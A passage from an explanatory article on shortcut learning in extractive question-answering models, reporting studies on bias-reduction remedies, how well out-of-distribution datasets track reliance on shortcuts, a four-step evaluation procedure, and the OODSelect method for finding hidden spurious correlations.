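A gain on another dataset is poor evidence that a remedy has removed its target shortcut. The remedy that reduced bias most did worst on the other datasets (AdversarialQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA), and the one that barely reduced it did best. When confidence regularisation targeted distance from the question's words, F1 on Natural Questions rose by 7.5 even though the bias grew from 8.6 to 9.7 points.

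The researchers suggest that the datasets share shortcuts, so a model can keep using them and still improve. Alternatively, the learned mixin may have been badly tuned. It lowered F1 on Natural Questions by 6.4 to 21.4 points, and its settings came from tests on a single shortcut. It was also very sensitive to the choice of bias model. Each result comes from one training run.

The table also shows that a smaller bias does not necessarily mean a better model. For answer length, the learned mixin cut the bias from 12.5 points to 0.9, far below the 13.6 for people. Exact match on long answers rose by only 1.4 points, so most of the reduction must have come from lower scores on short ones. Reducing one bias can also increase others. The learned mixin that targeted similarity between question and answer raised the bias for answer length by 3.0 points and for distance by 2.2.

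### Which datasets track reliance on shortcuts

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, compared the two kinds of test. They ranked ten SQuAD-trained models by exact match on SQuAD and on five other datasets, and also by how little each model relied on five shortcuts: answer length, distance from the question's words, shared words, shared rare words and names of the right type. They measured reliance as the relative drop in accuracy on SQuAD questions where the shortcut fails, with the same allowance for chance as before. Without that allowance, model A's drop from 90% to 70% would count as 22% reliance.

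The researchers trained five of the models themselves: BERT-base, ELECTRA-base, T5-large, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large. The other five were popular models they downloaded: ELECTRA-large, DeBERTa-v3-large, XLM-RoBERTa-large, another RoBERTa-base and a smaller distilled model.

They compared rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the number of model pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ten models form 45 pairs, and readers can count the pairs in opposite order from the published rankings. The last column shows the average reliance of a RoBERTa-large model trained on each dataset and tested on SQuAD.

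| Dataset | Kendall's tau with average reliance | Pairs in opposite order | Reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 4 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 5 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 5 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 6 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 20 | 3.2% |

Scores on SearchQA and Natural Questions tracked reliance on shortcuts far less closely than scores on SQuAD's own validation set did. For ten models, the tau between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so neither dataset shows a clear relationship with reliance. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the datasets' formats are the cause. SearchQA's texts contain markers between sections and those in Natural Questions contain references, so the scores may partly measure how well a model handles these.

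TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA did better than SQuAD by only one or two pairs out of 45, which is too small a difference to show that testing on them is more informative than an ordinary test. The comparison somewhat favours SQuAD, because its validation questions are used to measure both accuracy and reliance. General ability could also explain much of the agreement, since stronger models tend to score higher on most datasets and have smaller gaps. The downloaded models may not be fully comparable with the others, because most of them, judging by their names, were trained on SQuAD 2.0, a later version that adds unanswerable questions.

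T5-large scores highest on both NewsQA and Natural Questions, but its average reliance on shortcuts is 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-large, the least reliant model. (The paper calls this a 23% difference, but the figures give 29%.) About three quarters of the difference comes from answer length, where people also show a performance gap. T5-large relies less than ELECTRA-large on distance from the question's words, so it is debatable which is more robust. Of the other datasets, only SearchQA ranked ELECTRA-large first, and it was one of the two whose scores tracked reliance worst overall.

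A dataset that is useful for testing may be bad for training. Test results on TriviaQA tracked models' reliance on shortcuts best, but the model trained on TriviaQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts almost five times as much as the model trained on SQuAD did.

### A procedure for checking a dataset and a model

These results, together with the earlier experiments, suggest four checks.

1. **Report the answer distributions of the training and test data.** This means counting how often each answer, entity type, answer length and position is correct. If the two distributions match, the overall test score can't show whether a model relies on them. Duplicates need a separate count. According to figures reproduced in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, about a third of the test questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA repeat a training question in other words. Counts of repeated answers also depend on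 how many answers a dataset accepts. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* gives an average of 13.7 per question for TriviaQA and 1.2 for Natural Questions, which makes a match more likely in TriviaQA.

2. **Score each answer group separately.** The size of each group matters, because a score of 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 points. Human scores for the same groups help to show how much of a gap is due to difficulty. For a retriever, a hit should count only if the passage supports the answer, which Acc@100 does not check.

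3. **Train a partial-input baseline on the same data.** Testing an existing model without part of the input is not enough, as Shin and colleagues' filter for video questions showed.

4. **Test on a set with rebalanced answers.** If the groups are large enough, their existing scores can be reweighted:

   balanced accuracy = (accuracy in group 1 + … + accuracy in group k) / k.

   For model A, this gives (90 + 70) / 2 = 80%, four points below model B. Small groups need new questions.

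A test set with balanced answer frequencies is safer than one with reversed frequencies, like VQA-CP, because a model can exploit the reversal. But the balanced score can't replace separate scores for questions where the shortcut works and questions where it fails. A model that had learned the opposite of the shortcut might score 70% where it works and 90% where it fails, which averages to the same 80% as a model that scored 80% on both. Anyone who uses the balanced set to choose between models or settings also needs a second balanced set for the final test.

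### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Researchers can split a test set by a shortcut only if they already know of the shortcut, so a model with no measured bias may still rely on one that nobody has looked for. Štefánik and colleagues started with seven shortcuts identified in earlier work and kept the five that affected most of their models. For natural language inference, they found only three known shortcuts, too few for the same kind of study. Partial-input baselines can detect clues that nobody has identified, but they miss shortcuts that need the whole input, such as the word matching in HotpotQA.

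In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search for groups of examples on which models fail, without specifying a shortcut. They train many models on the same data and record which examples from a new source each model gets right. They then use their method, OODSelect, to look for a subset of those examples on which models with higher accuracy on the training source do worse. They check the result on models they did not use in the search.

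For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over all the images but −0.60 on a subset of about 55,000, more than three quarters of the total. In CivilComments, the only text dataset tested, the correlation was about −0.3 on a subset containing almost half of the 52,823 online comments. The correlation was close to zero on the hardest examples, so these subsets were not simply the hardest ones.

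The method requires between 710 and 4,200 trained models per dataset, and it doesn't identify the shortcut. The researchers had AI models describe what set the selected images apart, but the descriptions were unreliable. A negative correlation may also have a cause other than a shortcut. If two hospitals label the same condition differently, a model that learns the first hospital's labels more accurately will do worse at the second hospital on the cases where the labels differ.
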